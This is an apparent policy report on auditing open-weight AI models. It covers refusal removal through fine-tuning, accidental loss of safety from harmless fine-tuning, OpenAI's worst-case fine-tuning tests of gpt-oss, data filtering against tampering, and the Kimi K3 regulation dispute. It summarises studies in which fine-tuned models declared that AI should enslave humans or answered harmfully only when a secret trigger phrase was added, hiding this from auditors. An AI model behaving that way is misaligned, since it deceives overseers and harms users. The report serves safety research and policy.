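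Altered copies are also easy to find, so most people who want one don't need to make it. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) counted over 6,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered with a single refusal-removal method, up from about 600 in 2024. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool used in the newspaper's test, told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. Those are his own figures, and the download count doesn't show how many people have the models, because automated systems download them too. He also said that he had removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. If so, a pre-release audit of Gemma 4's refusals was already out of date for some copies on release day.

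These models run on private machines, so it is much harder to know what people do with them. AJ Vicens of Reuters reported in January 2026 that researchers had found hundreds of open models running on servers with their guardrails removed (*Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*). The other evidence is mostly anecdotal. Michigan Public describes a user of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have asked an "uncensored" AI about explosives, and a member of a cybercrime forum who recommended Weidmann's tool to someone planning scam calls.

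Such a model also has legitimate uses. Security researchers need one that will discuss attacks, and police may want one to simulate a terrorist plot. Weidmann defends his tool on broader grounds, comparing AI to a search engine and objecting to a handful of companies deciding what everyone else may ask. Auditors don't have to settle that argument, because the refusal rate from the original audit no longer applies to an altered model, whether criminals or researchers altered it.

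### Safety lost by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on data that nobody would call harmful. They used Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and helpful answers, and went through each only once. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8% after Alpaca and from 4.5% to 23.9% after Dolly. Llama 2-Chat 7B went from 0.3% to 16.1% and from 0.6% to 12.1%. (The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own standing instructions to the model.)

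These increases are smaller than those from deliberate removal, but they affect people who don't know anything has changed. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that fine-tunes a model as a tutor for high school students and trusts the original developer's safety work. The company would probably test whether the tutor explains algebra well, and the tutor might pass every test even though it had become several times more likely to help with fraud. Fraud and malware were among the subjects where harmless training weakened safety the most.

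When Qi and colleagues mixed examples of proper refusals into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful answers fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues also found that harmless fine-tuning raised harmfulness scores in newer models, though by less than malicious training did.

Fine-tuning can also accidentally cause harmful behavior unrelated to the training data. In the 2025 paper *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o solely on about 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. When asked open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the new model sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans or gave malicious advice. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a small set of questions, and the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers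 chose those questions, so 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would give such answers in everyday use.

When the training examples showed the user asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class, the effect went away. This suggests that the model had learned something about the assistant's character from the hidden flaws, not just a bad coding habit. The altered model still refused many harmful requests, so an auditor who only counted refusals could have passed it.

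Further audits can help most with accidental loss of safety training. A school or hospital that fine-tunes a model wants it to be safe and would probably run a standard safety test if someone gave it one. People who remove refusals on purpose will not ask for an audit, and they might be able to cheat if a rule required one. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 that gave harmful answers to only 4.2% of plain requests but to 63.3% of the same requests with a secret phrase added. An auditor who did not know the phrase would have thought the model almost as safe as the original.

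### New abilities

Removing a refusal exposes an ability the model already had. Further training, for example on thousands of working software attacks, might give the model an ability it lacked. That would be a different problem for an auditor, because no test of the original model could have found the new ability.

The early experiments did not test whether fine-tuning could make Llama 2 considerably better at deception or harassment, though Gade and colleagues expected that it could. Experience with open models makes this expectation reasonable. In a review of activity on its site, Hugging Face (2026) reports that fine-tuning a small model for a particular task often quickly narrows the gap between it and the most advanced models. Companies rely on this for document processing and coding.

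It is less clear how well fine-tuning works for dangerous tasks, because good training data for making a weapon is scarce and often secret, while data for a task like sorting invoices is easy to collect. The direct way to find out is to fine-tune a model for the dangerous task and measure the result, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss.

### The cost of auditing every copy

If an audit of the original model does not cover its derivatives, one answer is to audit those too, but there are a great many. In March 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models, including over 113,000 derivatives of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. By the summer the number of Qwen derivatives had reached 151,448, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives, and people were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives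 every day.

Suppose auditing one derivative costs $1,000, a deliberately low guess that would cover an automated test and a few hours of someone's time.

- Auditing all 151,448 Qwen derivatives once would cost about $151 million.
- At Volkov's price of $2.50, making the same number of altered models would cost about $379,000, or one four-hundredth as much. Even at the $200 of 2023 it would cost about $30 million.
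- Keeping up with new Qwen derivatives would cost between $66 million and $77 million a year. If each audit took one person one working day, it would need 300 to 350 full-time auditors for this family alone.

The raw counts overstate the work because many derivatives, such as compressed versions made to run on cheaper hardware, are not really new models. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced their lineage. One of their examples, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 derivatives. Of the 18 made directly from it, five were fine-tuned and 13 were compressed. One small family can't establish that the same proportion holds for Qwen, but if it did, the cost of a single round of audits would fall to about $42 million.

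Some derivatives are also several steps away from anything a developer tested. The Granite family had reached five generations, and Longpre and colleagues calculate in *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) that 7% of all downloads from Hugging Face go to models that people have modified at least twice. Each modification can accidentally make a model less safe. Laufer and colleagues found that model descriptions tend to get shorter and rely more on templates with each generation, and that about a third of all models have no description, so an auditor might struggle to find out what the last person changed.

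A regulator could save money by auditing only the most popular models. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, while the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. Auditing those 200 would cost $200,000 at $1,000 each, or $10 million for much more thorough audits at $50,000 each. This would be a sensible way to catch accidental loss of safety, since the harm from a badly fine-tuned tutoring model depends on how many students use it.

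It would do little to prevent deliberate misuse. Someone planning a crime needs only one altered copy, which could be obscure or made at home and never uploaded. No audit can cover that copy, whoever is legally responsible for it.

### What an audit of the original can still establish

Testing an open-weight model before release can still be useful, because in these experiments the model's abilities mostly survived in modified copies, even though its refusals did not. Lermen and colleagues' altered 70B model scored 0.63 on a broad exam of academic knowledge, compared with 0.62 for the original. Gade and colleagues' 13B model did slightly worse than the original on most of eight standard tests, and Volkov saw very little loss of ability in any of his versions.

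These tests measured general knowledge and reasoning, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities. The inference seems safe, because a model that retains its knowledge of chemistry can use it to answer harmful questions as well as harmless ones. However, removing safety training too aggressively can badly damage a model. When Hossain and colleagues sought the most harmful replies regardless of the effect on other abilities, the Qwen3 8B model's score on their knowledge test fell from 59% to 18%. Someone who wants capable help with causing harm will avoid that damage, so an auditor should assume that a modified copy can do about as much as the original.

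The auditor then has to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. A model that declines every question about pathogens scores badly on a pathogen test even if it knows the answers. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the non-profit FAR.AI, compared Llama 3 models of different sizes with and without their safeguards. With the safeguards removed, the larger models had more dangerous capabilities. The safeguards had hidden most of that difference. An audit based on refusals could therefore give a small model and a large one similar marks, even though the large one would be far more useful to a criminal who removed its safeguards.

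Even a good measurement of this kind is a minimum, because later fine-tuning may add abilities and better tools may get more out of the same weights. It is still worth having before release because it helps show how much harm an altered copy could do, which refusal counts don't measure. Volkov points out that a model can comply with every harmful request and still write gibberish. Gade and colleagues' reviewer rated their model's replies as somewhere between moderately and very helpful, yet Lermen and colleagues accepted that the models of the time posed only a limited risk of misuse.

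The companies' replies to the Financial Times can be judged by whether they consider what an altered copy could do. Google said that removal of refusals is a known problem for all open models, and that it tests its own rigorously before launch to help prevent such troubling examples. Gemma 3 presumably went through those tests, which did not prevent these examples. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said that it assesses what its open models can do and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds sufficient mitigations. Meta is right to start with what an open-weight model can do, but whether its policy works depends on what it accepts as a mitigation, because a refusal that someone can remove in ten minutes should not count as one.

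## gpt-oss: testing a model in its most dangerous fine-tuned form

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. First, its researchers fine-tuned the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it, then tested both that version and the planned release. Testing a deliberately dangerous version is the strongest technical answer so far to the objection that people can alter a model after an audit. If even the worst version others could make is not too dangerous, it matters much less that nobody can control the copies.

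Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly estimated harm by reporting how often a model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's paper on the tests, that refusal rates describe only the released version and that an attacker would start by removing the refusals.

### The attacker and the threshold

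The researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing power, but who could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. This attacker could spend about as much on modifying the model as the original training run would have cost. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts that run at 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour.

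OpenAI first trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making the model less capable. It then made two specialised versions, which it kept private. It trained one on biology problems with a web browser, and the other on hacking puzzles in which the player breaks into a deliberately flawed program.

OpenAI judged the results against its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks. A model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The framework also tracks cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The researchers did not fine-tune for self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from High there and they thought modest extra training was unlikely to change that.

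OpenAI compared the fine-tuned model with its closed model o3, which it had already judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, it used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker might get by tricking the public version.

### Scores in biology and hacking

| Biology test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
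|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
| Virology troubleshooting | Work out why an experiment failed | 40% | Above |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | Below |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published lab procedure | 54% | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished lab procedure | 36.4% | Below |

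The expert scores differ in kind. For example, the 80% is for the answers that most experts chose, but the model beat the 63% that marked a strong individual expert on that test. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused to answer them.

The fine-tuned model did well on knowledge that people can learn from text, but it was worse than experts at debugging laboratory work. It did about as well as o3 on tacit knowledge and worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four more tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser.

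Fine-tuning barely helped with hacking. The specialised version scored three points below o3 on professional-level puzzles, and its gain over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. No model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so fine-tuning had no refusals to remove. Most of the original's failures were general, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach.

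Repeated attempts could make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many, but someone trying to stay hidden on a live system probably couldn't.

### Marginal risk and the decision to release

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also considered marginal risk and decided that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss without being fine-tuned itself.

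In that comparison, the researchers fine-tuned only gpt-oss for harm and gave the other open models fewer tools. They therefore probably underestimated what an attacker could do with the other models, which makes the finding of a small marginal risk more believable.

The answer also depended on timing. OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out during testing. The fine-tuned gpt-oss had generally done better than DeepSeek R1 in SecureBio's tests, but OpenAI then found the two newer models competitive with it. Their release had lowered the marginal risk of gpt-oss. A developer that uses marginal risk as its release criterion therefore lets its least cautious competitors set part of the standard.

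Small increases in risk can also add up. Suppose a model becomes unacceptably dangerous at 60 points on some test, and the best open model scores 45. Five developers in turn publish models that each beat the previous best by three points. Each can truthfully call its marginal risk small, but the fifth model scores 60. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend considering absolute risk as well as marginal risk. OpenAI considered the absolute risk of gpt-oss by checking it against the High threshold.

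Tse and colleagues suggest that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. They also suggest a lower threshold for an open-weight model than for a closed one with the same abilities, because the closed model's developer still controls access. For the same reason, gpt-oss could pose more risk than o3 even if their scores were the same.

Capability scores can miss other risk factors. Wallace and colleagues mention how easy a model is to run or fine-tune, and how often it makes things up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. OpenAI's tests measured what gpt-oss could do by itself, so they did not cover that possibility.

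### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked three outside parties to comment on its method: SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They read a draft of the paper and details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations and marked 12 as urgent. OpenAI acted on 11 of the 22, including nine of the urgent ones. For example, it added training data on debugging lab procedures and created TroubleshootingBench from procedures that nobody had put online.

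One of the urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected was to stop using ProtocolQA in its thresholds because the test covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because it gave a signal that the other tests did not. According to METR (2025), ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the expert baseline. Without it, there would have been much less reason to call o3 safely below High, or to treat a model that scored below o3 as safe. o3 also fell short of the experts on the new TroubleshootingBench, which supported the same conclusion.

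METR made 17 of the recommendations and judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of METR's six urgent ones. The sixth was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI described its decision as a holistic process and later told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them. Outsiders could therefore judge whether the tests were sensible, but not whether the scores fell below the threshold for High capability.

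The terms of the review were also narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its public account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, although OpenAI had it remove a reference to a confidential draft. OpenAI fairly classifies the exercise as a methodology review, since the reviewers improved the tests but did not, as an auditor would, independently judge the model against published criteria.

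### How far the result can be trusted

A worst-case test depends on the skill and resources of whoever plays the attacker. OpenAI used its own training methods, which were among the best in the world. A developer with less skill or computing power might fail to bring out a dangerous ability and report that the model is safe, and readers of the report could not easily tell a safe model from a weak test. Outside testers could provide a check, but only if they can modify the model themselves. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, recommends full access because an auditor who can only send requests and read answers can't assess what modification would do.

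Even OpenAI may not have brought out the model's full dangerous capabilities. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that they used simple tools. An attacker might also restore some of the knowledge that OpenAI filtered out. METR adds that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker excluded some plausible cases, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then publishes the new weights.

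The result also becomes less informative over time. In August 2025, no model in OpenAI's tests could break into a simulated network unaided. In September 2026, OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* that its closed model Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. That does not mean gpt-oss can now do the same. But people have learned a great deal about building AI agents since 2025 and can use much stronger models to produce training data, so the old scores may understate what an attacker could get from the same weights today.

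Anyone with the skill can repeat the test with newer tools, and a worrying result would at least warn defenders. But it would come too late to stop the release, because nobody can recall the downloaded copies. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that in July 2025 OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing, and that people have since published hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed. Those versions do not by themselves undermine OpenAI's conclusion, because its researchers assumed attackers would make them.

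### Later worst-case tests

At least one other developer has since run a test of this kind. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how the AI company Thinking Machines assessed its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own evaluations, had four independent organisations test the models, and carried out a fine-tuning study to bring out their worst-case abilities. Like OpenAI, it mainly asked whether the release would add to the risk from existing open models. But it describes a finding that a model does not advance the dangerous frontier as "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangerous abilities easier to use.

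Tse and colleagues say worst-case testing under hostile fine-tuning is necessary before an open-weight release. They propose outside audits and the most intensive tests for models that surpass the closed frontier, and simpler evaluations for models well below it. This is sensible given the cost of such tests, and it would demand the most from releases like Kimi K3, a near-frontier model that anyone can download. But the testing remains voluntary, and Transformer notes that developers still decide on open-weight releases by their own judgement, with no shared standards.

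### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

A worst-case test measures how dangerous a modified model could become. Tamper-resistant training tries to lower that maximum, so that an audit result stays true for longer. Most early attempts suppressed knowledge in a finished model, and attackers could usually undo the change within a few hundred steps (weight updates) of fine-tuning.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop the model from learning the material in the first place. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with documents related to biological threats removed. A keyword search flagged any document with at least two suspicious terms. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text, while a milder one used a small AI classifier to keep some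 of them in the last stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training the model.

The filtered models did about as well as the others on general knowledge but much worse on questions about threat-related biology. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on roughly 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as the best earlier defences withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, so this protection is unlikely to disappear by accident.

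O'Brien and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a determined attacker. Their longest attack took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost $68 at $2 per chip-hour. Someone who can run 10,000 steps can easily run more. They think good training data may be the real obstacle. The harmless biology questions and documents they used cost other researchers more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

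Filtering also failed when the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt. The filtered models then answered questions about threat-related biology well. An attacker could therefore get around filtering by connecting the model to a search engine, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right passage may not need the model's help. Combining filtering with a method that disrupts the model's processing of dangerous topics made this attack harder, but no defence they tried withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages.

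Filtering can remove precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, but it seems to do little about general behaviour, such as a willingness to write abuse or help with fraud, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data. Hacking knowledge is probably hard to filter too, because much of it is also useful for ordinary programming.

OpenAI's experience suggests that mild filtering of training data achieves little. When training gpt-oss, the company filtered out some hazardous material and roughly halved the text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues still found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not cut this way.

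Two papers from late 2026 suggest different conclusions. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) went beyond filtering by actively suppressing medical knowledge during pre-training. With a model of one billion weights, an attacker needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as they did when the data had only been filtered. Stronger suppression made the model somewhat worse at other text, though this trade-off improved as models got larger. Medical knowledge was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the one-billion-weight model was far smaller than gpt-oss-120b.

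The other paper, *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026), retested the *Deep Ignorance* models. Preparing the filtered model before the attack took little compute and left its answers unchanged, but could erase its apparent advantage over the unfiltered model. After 293 steps, the prepared filtered model got 69.3% of its training questions right, against 68.9% for the unfiltered model and 58.5% for the filtered model without preparation. On new questions, the prepared model still scored lower than the unfiltered model, 54% against 60%, so filtering may have kept some of its benefit. The experiment was short, with three runs of each attack.

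Rosati and colleagues also proved that removing information alone can't guarantee resistance. They built a simple model that holds no information about a harmful task and still learns it in a single step. They accept that filtering can slow an attacker down, but an auditor can't infer how much from knowing that a developer removed the dangerous documents. A filtered model therefore needs a worst-case fine-tuning test too, and the tester has to try more than one kind of attack.

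## Kimi K3: a near-frontier model anyone can download

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that scored close to the best closed models. OpenAI chose to test gpt-oss in its most dangerous form before publishing it, but no government outside China could easily make Moonshot do the same. K3 is therefore a good test of whether governments can enforce a duty to check models before release on a foreign developer. Its release also set off a dispute in the United States over whether open-weight models need such checks.

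### What Moonshot released

Moonshot released K3 through its apps and API on July 16 and published the weights on July 27. The launch post, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), lists the model's size as 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open model. Moonshot recommends running it on 64 or more AI chips, so few people will run it at home, and most will use a copy that a company hosts. On the day the weights came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found seven providers offering K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models.

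The table gives some scores from Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were the leading public closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.AI, was a strong open model only a month old.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 46.2 |
| FrontierSWE (programming) | 81.2 | 86.6 | 71.3 | 67.3 |
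| SWE-Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, as a rating) | 1548 | 1583 | 1495 | 1260 |
| CritPt (research physics) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |

Moonshot accepts that K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. K3 won on SWE-Marathon, but Moonshot ran that test itself, and Fable 5 hit "fallbacks" on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the benchmarks modestly overstate how useful the model is in practice. He estimates that K3 is at least four months behind the best closed models, and his best guess is six.

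### What testing came before the weights

Moonshot published little about safety at launch. In its post, it warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are unclear, but it reported no safety tests, and the model card has no safety section. The technical report released with the weights does cover hacking. *Kimi K3*, a summary of that report in the newsletter arxiviq, says the model found 16 previously unknown flaws in open-source software. It did worse at building complete attacks, and failed in 75% of the cases that required taking control of an operating system's core. Moonshot may have run other tests privately, but it published these results only when it released the weights, too late for anyone to object.

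Mowshowitz reports that Moonshot did not submit K3 for the White House's voluntary 30-day review. UK AISI and its US government counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted version anyway. They published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, four days before Moonshot released the weights.

One of their tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never ran the attacker's own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

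The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Real networks would often be harder to attack, since the simulated one had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The testers ran the closed models with their outer safeguards off to measure what the models could do, but ordinary customers get them with the safeguards on.

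K3's weakness at hacking may not last. The Decoder suggests a possible explanation is distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. If K3 learned partly from Claude, and Claude refuses many hacking requests, K3 would have had few good examples to copy. A developer that collected its own examples could close that gap without making its models more capable overall.

### A lag of four to seven months

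Shortly before K3's weights came out, UK AISI estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes how the institute gives open and closed models the same tasks, finds the closed models that score about the same as each open one, and counts the months between their release dates.

The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones for experts with ten years' experience. It also ran each model ten times on the simulated company network it later used for K3.

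| Open model | On the short tasks | On the simulated network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |

The estimate of four to seven months therefore applies to GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time. DeepSeek V4-Pro, from another Chinese company, was further behind on the network attack. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

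AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests and a model can stall through poor planning as well as poor hacking. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The estimate covers only hacking, and the lag in biology may differ.

The weaker model's lower cost narrows the practical gap further. On tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. A full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though the extra attempts help only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds.

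The lag gives defenders time to prepare, because pre-release tests of a closed model can show what attackers may be able to do with an open one later in the year. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen. A lag of four to seven months would put an open model of the same strength between August and November, but the institute warns against using its estimate this way because open developers may not be able to repeat such a large jump on the usual schedule.

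### The open-weights letter and Anthropic's reply

K3 arrived while the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese AI companies that it accused of distilling American models. Twenty-five companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), on July 24. More than 270 had signed by August 3. Google and OpenAI held back at first but later joined.

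The signatories argue that open weights let hospitals, universities and small companies adapt advanced AI without depending on one supplier. They also argue that open weights improve safety. In their view, defenders need models comparable to those attackers will use, and a broad community of researchers can find weaknesses that a closed company might miss. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. They still oppose "premature restrictions" and want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

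The concession weakens that last request. Anthropic could withdraw Claude Fable 5 for a time, but Moonshot can't do the same with K3.

Anthropic did not sign. On July 27 it published a statement in which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about criminals, who are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip exports, a crackdown on large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

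Amodei also disputed the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he fears that a capable model could help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while a defence against it would take years to roll out. He wants tests to settle such questions. Testing is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but it can't show whether attackers or defenders will make better use of the model.

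Critics suspect that testing would restrict open models in practice. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and others see a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. A test could in effect ban open models if, for example, it required developers to show that criminals could not use their models for a serious cyberattack. A company with a closed model could pass by relying on filters and account checks. An open-weight developer has mainly refusals, which anyone can remove, so every open model above a certain ability would fail.

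A pre-release test doesn't have to have that result, since gpt-oss stayed below OpenAI's threshold even without its refusals. Whether testing amounts to a ban depends on the threshold and on how far a model exceeds it. Anthropic's statement gives no threshold, and Axios noted that the US had no detailed safety standards at the time. A regulator that failed a very capable open model would be banning its release. Supporters of mandatory testing need to defend that outcome, because a test that could never block a release would only be a reporting requirement.

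Both sides have money at stake. Shepard (2026) writes in Fortune that open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips, and cloud companies can charge for the computing power they need. Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Amodei acknowledged a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. Mandatory tests would bind Anthropic too, and it had backed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests every six months, while OpenAI endorsed a version without that requirement. But a large company can afford such tests more easily than a small one.

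Commercial interest doesn't predict everyone's position. *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026) named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown, but two of the three signed the letter within days. The law firm Mishcon de Reya considers Anthropic's concerns about hacking credible, but says restrictions may favour large AI companies and will not keep advanced capabilities from sophisticated attackers.

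### Reaching a developer in Beijing

A government can enforce a testing duty most easily against a company that has staff, property or customers in its territory. Moonshot sells subscriptions and API access abroad, so it has foreign revenue to lose. Dean Ball, who worked in the White House before joining OpenAI, wondered publicly whether California's attorney general or the EU's AI Office would try to make Moonshot follow their rules. Mowshowitz presumed that Moonshot would not comply and that neither regulator would act for now. A developer that published weights and sold nothing would have even less reason to comply. A fine after release would leave the weights online.

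Chinese authorities have much more power over Moonshot, but they have supported the release so far. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) promoted K3 two days after its launch. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because China would benefit too. Mowshowitz guesses that Beijing will support open models for as long as it can and restrict them firmly once it sees a serious danger. Until Beijing either cooperates or restricts open models itself, other governments have to rely on domestic controls.

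A government could order hosting sites to remove the files, but Moonshot also links to ModelScope, a Chinese site where other governments would struggle to enforce such an order.

Rules for cloud services would achieve more, because K3 is so hard to run. The largest hosts are also easy to identify, because Moonshot's licence requires any company that sells access to the model to sign a separate agreement if its revenue exceeds $20 million over 12 months, Willison reports. A regulator could set misuse rules for hosts on its territory, as Narayanan and Kapoor proposed. It could also bar them from offering highly capable models that haven't passed a test. Moonshot would then lose customers and licence income unless it submitted K3 for testing, much as a foreign carmaker loses sales if its cars fail local safety rules.

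There is some evidence that K3's behaviour depends on who hosts it. Anzen Research, a small independent group, audited K3 both with Moonshot's filters and on an unfiltered outside service. Its measures of misaligned behaviour and persuasion differed several-fold between the two, and some of its refusal figures reflected the provider's filters more than the model. Rules for hosts would still not cover anyone with enough chips to run K3 privately. TechInformed notes that the licence's conditions do not apply to internal use, so such a user would not need an agreement with Moonshot.

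Governments can also discourage businesses from using foreign models. Ball said that several US departments and Congress had already blocked their staff from using Chinese AI. Emil Michael, a senior defence official, disputed this and said that Congress had restricted only some uses of DeepSeek's models. Ball expected agencies to issue warnings that would lead regulated companies to avoid Chinese models without a formal ban. Such warnings could protect companies from hidden flaws and put commercial pressure on Moonshot, but they would not affect criminals. They would also make legitimate work harder. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

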